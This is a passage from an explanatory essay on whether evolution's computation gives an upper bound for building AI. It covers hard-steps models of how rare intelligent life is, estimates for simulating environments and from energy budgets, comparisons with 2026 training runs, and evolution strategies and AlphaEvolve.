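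The dates are strong evidence against short average waits. Eukaryotes appeared about 2 billion years after life did, and if such a step took 100 million years on average, a wait that long would have a probability of about 2 in a billion. But the dates are no evidence against very long averages, because those all predict the same spacing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues initially gave 18% probability to averages that would give a planet like Earth more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. After considering the dates, they lowered that to 0.03%. They then put nearly 99% on averages that make the chance less than 1 in 10^12, and 89% on averages that make it less than 1 in 10^24, which is about one planet per observable universe.

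Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare. Their estimate of how rare depends heavily on the upper limit they set for a step's average time, 10^19 years, which they admit is arbitrary. A higher limit makes intelligent life look rarer, and fossil dates can't show which limit is right. But they also calculated how low the limit would have to be to change the conclusion. With three steps, being even 10% confident that a planet has better than a one-in-ten chance of producing intelligent life requires assuming that no step takes more than about 40 billion years on average. They see no basis for that assumption, since a step that needs a precise combination of chance events could take almost any length of time.

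Adopting self-indication would reverse the result, as they acknowledge. The other way to reverse it is to explain the long waits by something other than luck.

### Waiting for the planet

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) offer such an explanation in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues, who include specialists in the joint history of life and the Earth, think the Earth's environment is such a reason. Evolution may have had no hard steps, and may only have had to wait until the environment allowed each advance.

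Their best-documented example is oxygen. The air contained almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, which probably ruled out eukaryotes and animals for the first half of Earth's history. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The air has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88%. On this view, humans appeared late in Earth's history because the planet could not support them earlier.

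Mills and colleagues also have to explain why the supposed hard steps seem to have happened only once. One possibility is that other lineages took the same steps and died out. Ordinary algae and plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had taken in a different photosynthetic bacterium around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that this step had happened more than once.

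Evolutionary success can also prevent a step from happening again. The first photosynthetic organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any later ones that were still evolving the chemistry, and the oxygen destroyed the conditions in which life began. Mills and colleagues conclude that a step can be unique without being improbable, but they don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

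The account by Mills and colleagues leaves two gaps. First, oxygen may have been slow to build up, but their account also needs the build-up to be likely. If most planets never get that far, intelligence still depends on luck, in geology rather than biology. Second, the air had been breathable for some 400 million years before humans appeared. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, point out that animals have been big enough to carry a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years. Oxygen can't explain that part of the wait, which matters most for the upper-limit argument.

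Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried adding oxygen to their model. They let animals colonise the land only after oxygen rose, and intelligence evolve only after that. Faster steps then fitted the dates better, but more than 60% of the probability was still on average step times that give a planet less than one chance in 10^12 of evolving intelligence.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two explanations. Some steps were hard, and some were followed by long delays while the planet changed. Suppose that the delays add up to D. Taking them out of the habitable period, spacing the n steps evenly over what remains and then putting the delays back gives an average date for the last step of

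(n × habitable period + D)/(n + 1).

If humans appeared 80% of the way through a period of 5.7 billion years, the best fit without delays is four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit is between two and three. Watson's candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and the combination of traits that separates humans from other apes. Watson's version is therefore more encouraging for engineers than Carter's, though it still treats the final step to humans as hard.

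### What could settle it

The two accounts make opposite predictions about other planets. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects them to be so rare that astronomers almost certainly won't find one. Oxygen alone wouldn't be conclusive evidence of life, because sunlight and minerals can also produce it. Oxygen together with methane would be much stronger evidence, since the two gases react with each other and something has to keep replacing both.

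Small, dim stars called red dwarfs provide another test of the hard-steps model. They last about a trillion years, so a planet orbiting one might have 200 times as long as Earth to produce intelligence. With four hard steps, its chance of doing so would be 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, times greater. We should then be surprised to find ourselves orbiting the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less hospitable. If climate models show that such planets are about as habitable as Earth, that would cast serious doubt on the hard-steps model.

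Geologists can look for evidence on Earth by comparing when each evolutionary step became possible with when it happened. A short gap suggests that the environment had been the obstacle, while a long gap suggests that the step depended on luck. The evidence so far is ambiguous. There was enough oxygen for eukaryotes by about 2.2 billion years ago, and their oldest fossils are about 1.65 billion years old. Watson considers this gap short enough to raise doubts about whether the step was hard, but half a billion years is also a long delay for an easy step.

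A second, independent origin of life or of eukaryote-like cells would be more decisive, because it would rule out extreme improbability for that step. None of these tests covers the step from apes to humans. Finding signs of technology on other planets would be the most direct evidence about that step, and Mills and colleagues expect such signs to be common on old planets if there are no hard steps.

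### What luck adds to the evolution anchor

The usual way to allow for luck is to divide Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by the chance of success. This assumes that engineers start from scratch after every failure, as evolution does on each separate planet.

Hard steps don't require that. A planet fails because its time runs out, but a computer simulation has no such limit. Engineers could let the search continue until the next step happened, so the compute required would depend on the sum of the waits instead of the product of the odds. The table compares the two approaches, with waits measured in habitable periods of 5.5 billion years. It shows how many orders of magnitude each approach adds to the compute for one full-length run, which would take about 10^42 FLOP at Cotra's rate for animal nervous systems.

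| Hard steps | Average wait for each | Added by restarting | Added by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 periods | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 periods | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 10 periods | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 periods | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 1,000 periods | 24.7 | 3.8 |

The correction to the anchor can therefore be modest even if a planet's chance of success is tiny. If intelligence required seven steps that each took ten habitable periods on average, it would evolve on about one planet in 50 billion, but a search that kept running would need only 70 times as much computation. The correction becomes enormous only if a single step is extremely hard, and we can't rule that out from the dates.

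Other proposed corrections concern the amount of computation evolution performed. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a method by the researcher Ege Erdil, who took all the energy Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into computation at the theoretical maximum efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt argue that living things are far less efficient. Using the efficiency of the human brain or the human body instead lowers the result by four to six orders of magnitude, to 6 × 10^40 or 2 × 10^40 FLOP. Both figures are slightly below Cotra's. They make it less likely that she left out a great deal of computation, but they don't show how lucky evolution was, because the sunlight a planet receives doesn't depend on whether intelligence evolves there.

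### Dead ends that leave no trace

Continuing the search works only if the next step remains possible. In Shulman and Bostrom's dead-end scenario, it doesn't, because the first kind of nervous system to evolve blocks any better one. In this scenario, some nervous system evolves quickly on every planet with animals, but only one kind in a million can be extended to human-level intelligence.

If only one in a million nervous systems could be extended to produce intelligence, the lucky planets would have the same history as planets in a universe where every nervous system can be extended. Nervous systems would appear at the same time, and intelligence would follow after the same wait. Earth's record would therefore look the same even if the chance of success were a million times lower.

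Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modelled dead ends and found that they also weaken the limits on recent luck. If a step needs 1,000 habitable periods on average, and a dead end typically closes it off within a hundredth of one, only about one planet in 100,000 completes the step. Those that do take around 55 million years, because slower ones have already failed, so a very hard step can look quick. Catastrophes that undo progress have the same effect. If each advance made a lineage easier to wipe out, the lucky steps would come closer and closer together towards the present, and several could have fallen within the last 500 million years.

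The same could be true of the last 6 million years. If small populations of human ancestors were always at risk of dying out, more than one hard step might have happened since the split from chimpanzees, and the 0.8% calculated earlier would be too low. That figure is reliable only if progress, once made, was unlikely to be lost.

Engineers repeating the search would lose a lot of work to dead ends, because they would have to start again after each one. But if they had a million kinds of nervous system to try, they could abandon each run as soon as the design stopped improving, provided they could tell a design that had reached its limit from one that was improving slowly.

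## What AI training so far says about the limit

Allowing for luck multiplies the computation estimated for one run of evolution's search, and critics dispute that estimate too. Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP counts only the activity of nerve cells. Engineers have trained AI systems that outdo most people at many tasks using about a hundred-trillionth as much computation. This fits the upper limit, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because those systems learned from people, whom evolution had already produced.

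### A world for the neurons to live in

Sempere argues that a program re-running evolution would have to simulate the environment as well as the brains, because neurons respond to their surroundings. A program learning to play Go similarly has to keep track of the board. How much computation this adds depends on how detailed the environment must be for intelligence to evolve, which nobody knows. Sempere's examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere.

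Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied computing speeds like these by the 10^16 seconds in Cotra's estimate. Running one Minecraft world for that long would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a computer built for simulating the atmosphere would perform 4 × 10^29 FLOP, both negligible next to 10^41 FLOP. But a world built for one player could hardly hold 10^21 animals, so these totals are probably far too low.

Defenders of Cotra's figure reply that simulating the neurons takes so much computation that simulating a detailed world would add little. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square metres. If every 10-by-10-metre square had its own graphics card running at 10^12 FLOP per second, the cards would together perform half as much computation as the neurons. This argument works for scenery that many animals share, but it fails if every worm needs its own card to compute what it touches and smells.

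| What the program simulates | FLOP per second | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons only (Cotra) | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 |
| A graphics card for every 100 square metres | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 |
| A graphics card for every worm-sized animal | 10^33 | 10^49 |
| Every relevant atom, at one operation per second | 10^44 | 10^60 |

The last row comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an online essay that raises a more basic objection. Learning improves a child's brain, so it makes sense to count the brain's computation. But evolution improves DNA, and a neuron's activity matters to it only through its effect on survival, as do the heart, the gut and the weather. The essay therefore counts atoms, taking 10^28 in each of 10^10 people and multiplying by a million to cover other life and the environment. It gives the total as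 10^70, but its own factors give 10^60. Even the lower figure assumes one operation per atom per second. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, which would add another 15 orders of magnitude.

Nobody would simulate evolution atom by atom, and according to the essay, there is little reason to think engineers will run into its bound. Cotra expected the environment to take less computation than the brains, noting that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games do, and that supplying text takes almost none. The forecaster Misha Yagudin told Sempere that an extra 10% would fall within the estimate's precision, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster. Since Cotra's distribution has a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, even a factor of ten seems tolerable.

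The objection weakens the reasoning behind the limit more than the number itself. Someone has to decide what to leave out of the simulated world, and a world that takes little compute to simulate might lack whatever made intelligence useful. Choosing well takes some understanding of why intelligence evolved. Karnofsky's version appealed to people with no theory of intelligence because it assumed engineers could copy evolution without that understanding.

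### Counting sunlight

Erdil's estimate starts from sunlight instead of neurons, with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year. It converts that energy into computation using Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. After rough reductions for the inefficiency of real systems and for energy that evolution never used, Erdil got 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

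Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human body or brain, which gave them upper limits of about 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. They assumed that people get more computation from a joule than the Earth does on average, so these totals should be too high.

Ahuja and Schmidt's stated assumptions don't lead to those numbers. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP per second gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. The energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, so the total should be 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Using the whole body's power, about 100 watts, gives 4 × 10^46. Both totals are more than two million times the reported figures, and they don't mention a reduction of that size in their explanation. Even with the lowest brain speed they cite, 10^12 FLOP per second, the totals are thousands of times too high.

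The close match with Cotra's 10^41 therefore doesn't confirm that figure. We can make the method match by estimating how much energy reached nervous systems. If living things captured a thousandth of the energy, animals got a hundredth of that, and nervous tissue used a tenth of the animals' share, the total would be 2 × 10^41. But these fractions are guesses, and equally reasonable ones could change the total by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so no energy budget accounts for what it would take to simulate Sempere's environment.

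### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a higher figure from the *New York Times* of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about fifty million times as many as for the company's first GPT model in 2018.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on the evidence. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, complains that almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a crude estimate, because the companies don't publish the numbers. Even an error of a factor of 30 hardly matters here, though it would matter a great deal in comparing two companies.

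The table compares the training runs with some of Cotra's anchors. The last column shows how long all the nervous systems on Earth would take to do the same amount of computation, at Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second. The evolution anchor comes to about 300 million years, not 600 million, because Cotra rounded the time down to 10^16 seconds.

| | FLOP | Time for all nervous systems |
|---|---|---|
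| One human brain over 30 years | 10^24 | 0.1 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10^27 | 100 seconds |
| Cotra's human-lifetime anchor | 10^27 | 100 seconds |
| Cotra's neural-network anchors | 10^32 to 10^37 | 4 months to 30,000 years |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 300 million years |

The largest runs have thus reached the median of Cotra's lowest anchor, which starts from the computation a brain does while growing up and adds an allowance for the inefficiency of artificial systems. The evolution anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, is still 14 orders of magnitude away. Epoch AI describes a data centre with the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. It would need about 4.5 trillion years to do that much computation. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch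 AI estimates they have since 2020, they would reach the anchor in about 20 years, but nobody knows whether chip factories and electricity supplies could keep up.

Training with so little computation has produced mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. It completes 72.6% of the tasks on a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 trial in which the institute gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

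AI can now do things that no animal and very few people can do, but it still fails at parts of ordinary office work. None of this counts against the upper limit. If models like these become transformative at, say, 10^30 FLOP, the limit will have been correct but eleven orders of magnitude above what was needed. That would support Yudkowsky's complaint that evolution's computation is a poor guide to how much engineers need.

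### Why Cotra's forecast was late

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error in Cotra's dates to her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let engineers get the same result from less computation. Her forecast combined this progress with growth in computing power. Alexander, relying on a comparison by John Crox, reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, got spending and chip prices about right. But they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. Over six years, the computation needed for the same result falls about fivefold at the first rate and more than 700-fold at the second.

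Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition. By 2019, programs could match a 2012 system with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could work on that task directly, and she said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more room for improvement remains.

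Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast date for AGI moved to 2030.

The evolution anchor did not cause the delay. According to the retrospective, keeping only the most plausible anchor, the one based on the human brain, barely changes the forecast. The error still matters for the upper limit, because engineers were improving their methods much faster than Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky had expected the requirement to keep falling as people learned more. He had also expected new paradigms that would make such calculations useless, but Alexander finds no sign of one so far.

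It is less clear that the same savings would apply to simulated evolution, because the measured gains come from training neural networks on data. A better way of training a language model doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate an ocean. Cotra let algorithmic progress reduce the evolution anchor by a factor of up to 100,000, to 10^36 FLOP. If the threefold annual gain did apply, the full reduction would take between ten and eleven years.

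### What a gradient adds

Gradient descent, the usual way to train these models, differs from natural selection in a way that could account for much of the gap. A program measures how wrong the network's outputs are, then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. With the computation of about three forward runs, the program can therefore find the slope in every direction and adjust all the parameters together, even if there are billions of them.

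Selection uses only each variant's overall performance. In a network with 10^12 parameters, a small random change to all of them is almost at right angles to the best direction, the gradient, and typically achieves only about a millionth as much as a step of the same length along it. The best of 1,000 random changes does about three times better. To match one gradient step, a program that kept the best of 1,000 variants each round would need about 300,000 rounds, or 300 million runs of the network.

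MacKay's model of a sexual population shows the same difference on a smaller scale. When half of a genome's 10,000 bits are wrong, selection corrects about 40 of them in the first generation. A method that measured the effect of each bit separately would correct all 5,000 at once.

Nature has no equivalent of the backward pass for genes. The backward pass requires a known chain of calculations from each parameter to the final error, with every step smooth enough to have a slope, and no such chain connects a letter of DNA to the number of grandchildren an animal has. Training also gives far more feedback than natural selection does. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and Meta trained one of its Llama models on about 15 trillion tokens. Each prediction is compared with the correct answer, whereas an animal's reproductive success is a single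 noisy score for its whole life.

Gradient descent is a form of hill-climbing, so a rugged landscape could stop it too. Cotra worried that it could get stuck in bad local minima, but these have caused little trouble in practice. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that the places where training of large networks slows down are mostly saddle points, which slope downhill in at least one direction. Fisher had made much the same argument against Wright, that the more dimensions there are, the harder it is for a point to be a peak in all of them. In 2018 two research groups found that separately trained networks can often be joined by a path along which performance hardly changes, much like a neutral network in biology.

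These findings give limited support to the idea that high-dimensional search rarely gets stuck. Engineers abandon designs that gradient descent can't train, so the networks they study have unusually smooth landscapes. The findings also cover only the search over one design's parameters, whereas evolution had to find the design too.

### What the models inherited

People invented the architectures and training methods for AI models and wrote most of the text they were trained on. Evolution had no engineers or written text to draw on. The 10^27 FLOP used for GPT-6 Astra therefore covers only the last stage of a much longer search, and we can't infer from it how much compute the whole search would take from scratch.

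We can roughly estimate the computation that people contributed. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, 100,000 researchers thinking for 40 years each would perform about 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times more than the largest training run. If each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had 30 years of brain activity, the total would be 10^35 FLOP, a generous upper bound on the thinking behind everything humans have written. Both totals are far below 10^41, but neither includes the search that produced human brains, which is the part in dispute.

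Someone forecasting the cost of AI can legitimately count the inherited text as a saving, because engineers do have it and the upper limit was always on what they would have to spend. But success with that text doesn't show that intelligence is easy to find, just as a student who passes an exam after reading the answers shows that they can be learned, not that they were easy to discover.

In Kosoy's model, human intelligence includes a hard module that evolution found by luck, and engineers would have to copy it from the human brain. Training on human text might copy some of what that module does without anyone understanding it. If so, language models would succeed just as well in a world where evolution had been extraordinarily lucky as in one where intelligence was easy to evolve.

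The models provide some evidence about Lin's objection that nobody knows how to specify a searchable space containing a good enough architecture. Engineers found a usable architecture without copying the brain's wiring, and its performance kept improving as they added computation. Good architectures can't be as rare as Lin feared, at least for a learner trained on human text.

Some systems have learned without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated one of the world's best players. But its designers gave it the rules, a clear signal of who had won, and a perfect simulation of the board that took very little compute. A general intelligence that learned this way would be much better evidence about search from scratch, but nobody has built one.

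### Evolution strategies on language models

Engineers can also apply variation and selection to the models directly. In an evolution strategy, a program makes m copies of a network, adds different random noise to the parameters of each copy and scores the results. It then moves the original parameters θ towards the noise that did well:

new θ = θ + α × (s₁ε₁ + s₂ε₂ + … + sₘεₘ)/m.

Here ε is the noise added to a copy, s is that copy's score compared with the average, and α sets the size of the step. The program needs no backward pass. Because every copy contributes to the result, the method is more like sexual recombination than like picking a single winner.

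In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train networks to play video games and control simulated bodies. Those networks were tiny by today's standards, and most people expected the method to fail on networks with billions of parameters. With m copies of a model with n parameters, each step captures roughly √(m/n) of the gradient. For 30 copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 0.006%.

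In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to adjust all the parameters of existing language models, the largest with about 8 billion, using only 30 copies of the model per step. On one task, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, the evolution strategy beat the standard reinforcement learning methods, which use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely.

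Thirty random guesses are enough in 8 billion dimensions probably because few of those dimensions matter for the task. Random changes in the rest do little harm, so the search behaves as if the space were much smaller. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) supports this explanation. Gan and Isola added random noise to trained models, kept the variants that scored best on a task and combined their answers by vote. This did about as well as standard methods, without any climbing. It worked only with large, well-trained models, because better variants of small ones were too rare to find by guessing.

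Most of the optimisation had therefore happened during the initial training, when gradient descent on human text moved the model to a part of the landscape where improvements were common almost everywhere. This resembles the claim that evolution benefited from a well-organised genome, because in both cases a small search succeeds thanks to a large one that came before it.

Training a model from scratch is harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues added a simplified form of noise to each copy of a model, which lets a computer test huge numbers of copies together. They used this method to train a small language model from random parameters, with populations of more than 200,000. The experiment shows that a model can start to learn language without gradients, but this one was far weaker than those that companies train by gradient descent, and it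 too learned from human text.

Changes that look harmless on one task can also damage other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies came close to a standard reinforcement learning method on mathematics and reasoning with similar computation, but the models lost more of their earlier abilities. Evolution strategies also made much larger and more widespread changes to the models' parameters. A direction that is flat for one task may be steep for another, and training scored only one. Natural selection acts on the whole animal at once, which protects its other abilities but leaves less selection for any one of them.

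### Mutations from a language model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, keeps selection but replaces random mutation with changes proposed by a language model. A person supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. AlphaEvolve shows the model some of the best programs found so far, along with their scores, and asks for a change that might improve them. It runs and scores each new program, then stores the promising ones in a database. The database keeps several separate groups of programs so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. Wright proposed small, partly isolated groups for a similar reason.

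AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs. DeepMind tested it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. Within Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and it sped up part of the software used to train Gemini, the family of models that proposes AlphaEvolve's mutations.

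AlphaEvolve's designers tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them. Results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, so selection helped. Results also got worse when the designers used only a small language model or left out background information about the problem, so the quality of the mutations mattered too. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with a weaker language model, needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

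Shulman and Bostrom listed evolution's failure to learn from past mutations among its main inefficiencies, and AlphaEvolve gives an idea of how much less trial and error is needed when variation is informed. Random edits to a computer program nearly always break it, while edits from a language model, which AlphaEvolve uses, usually run and often draw on an idea that some programmer has used before. This advantage comes from knowledge that people built up over decades, not from selection. AlphaEvolve also works only where a computer can score each attempt quickly and reliably. Matrix multiplication algorithms can be scored this way, but nobody has a test for general intelligence that a program couldn't learn to pass without being generally intelligent.
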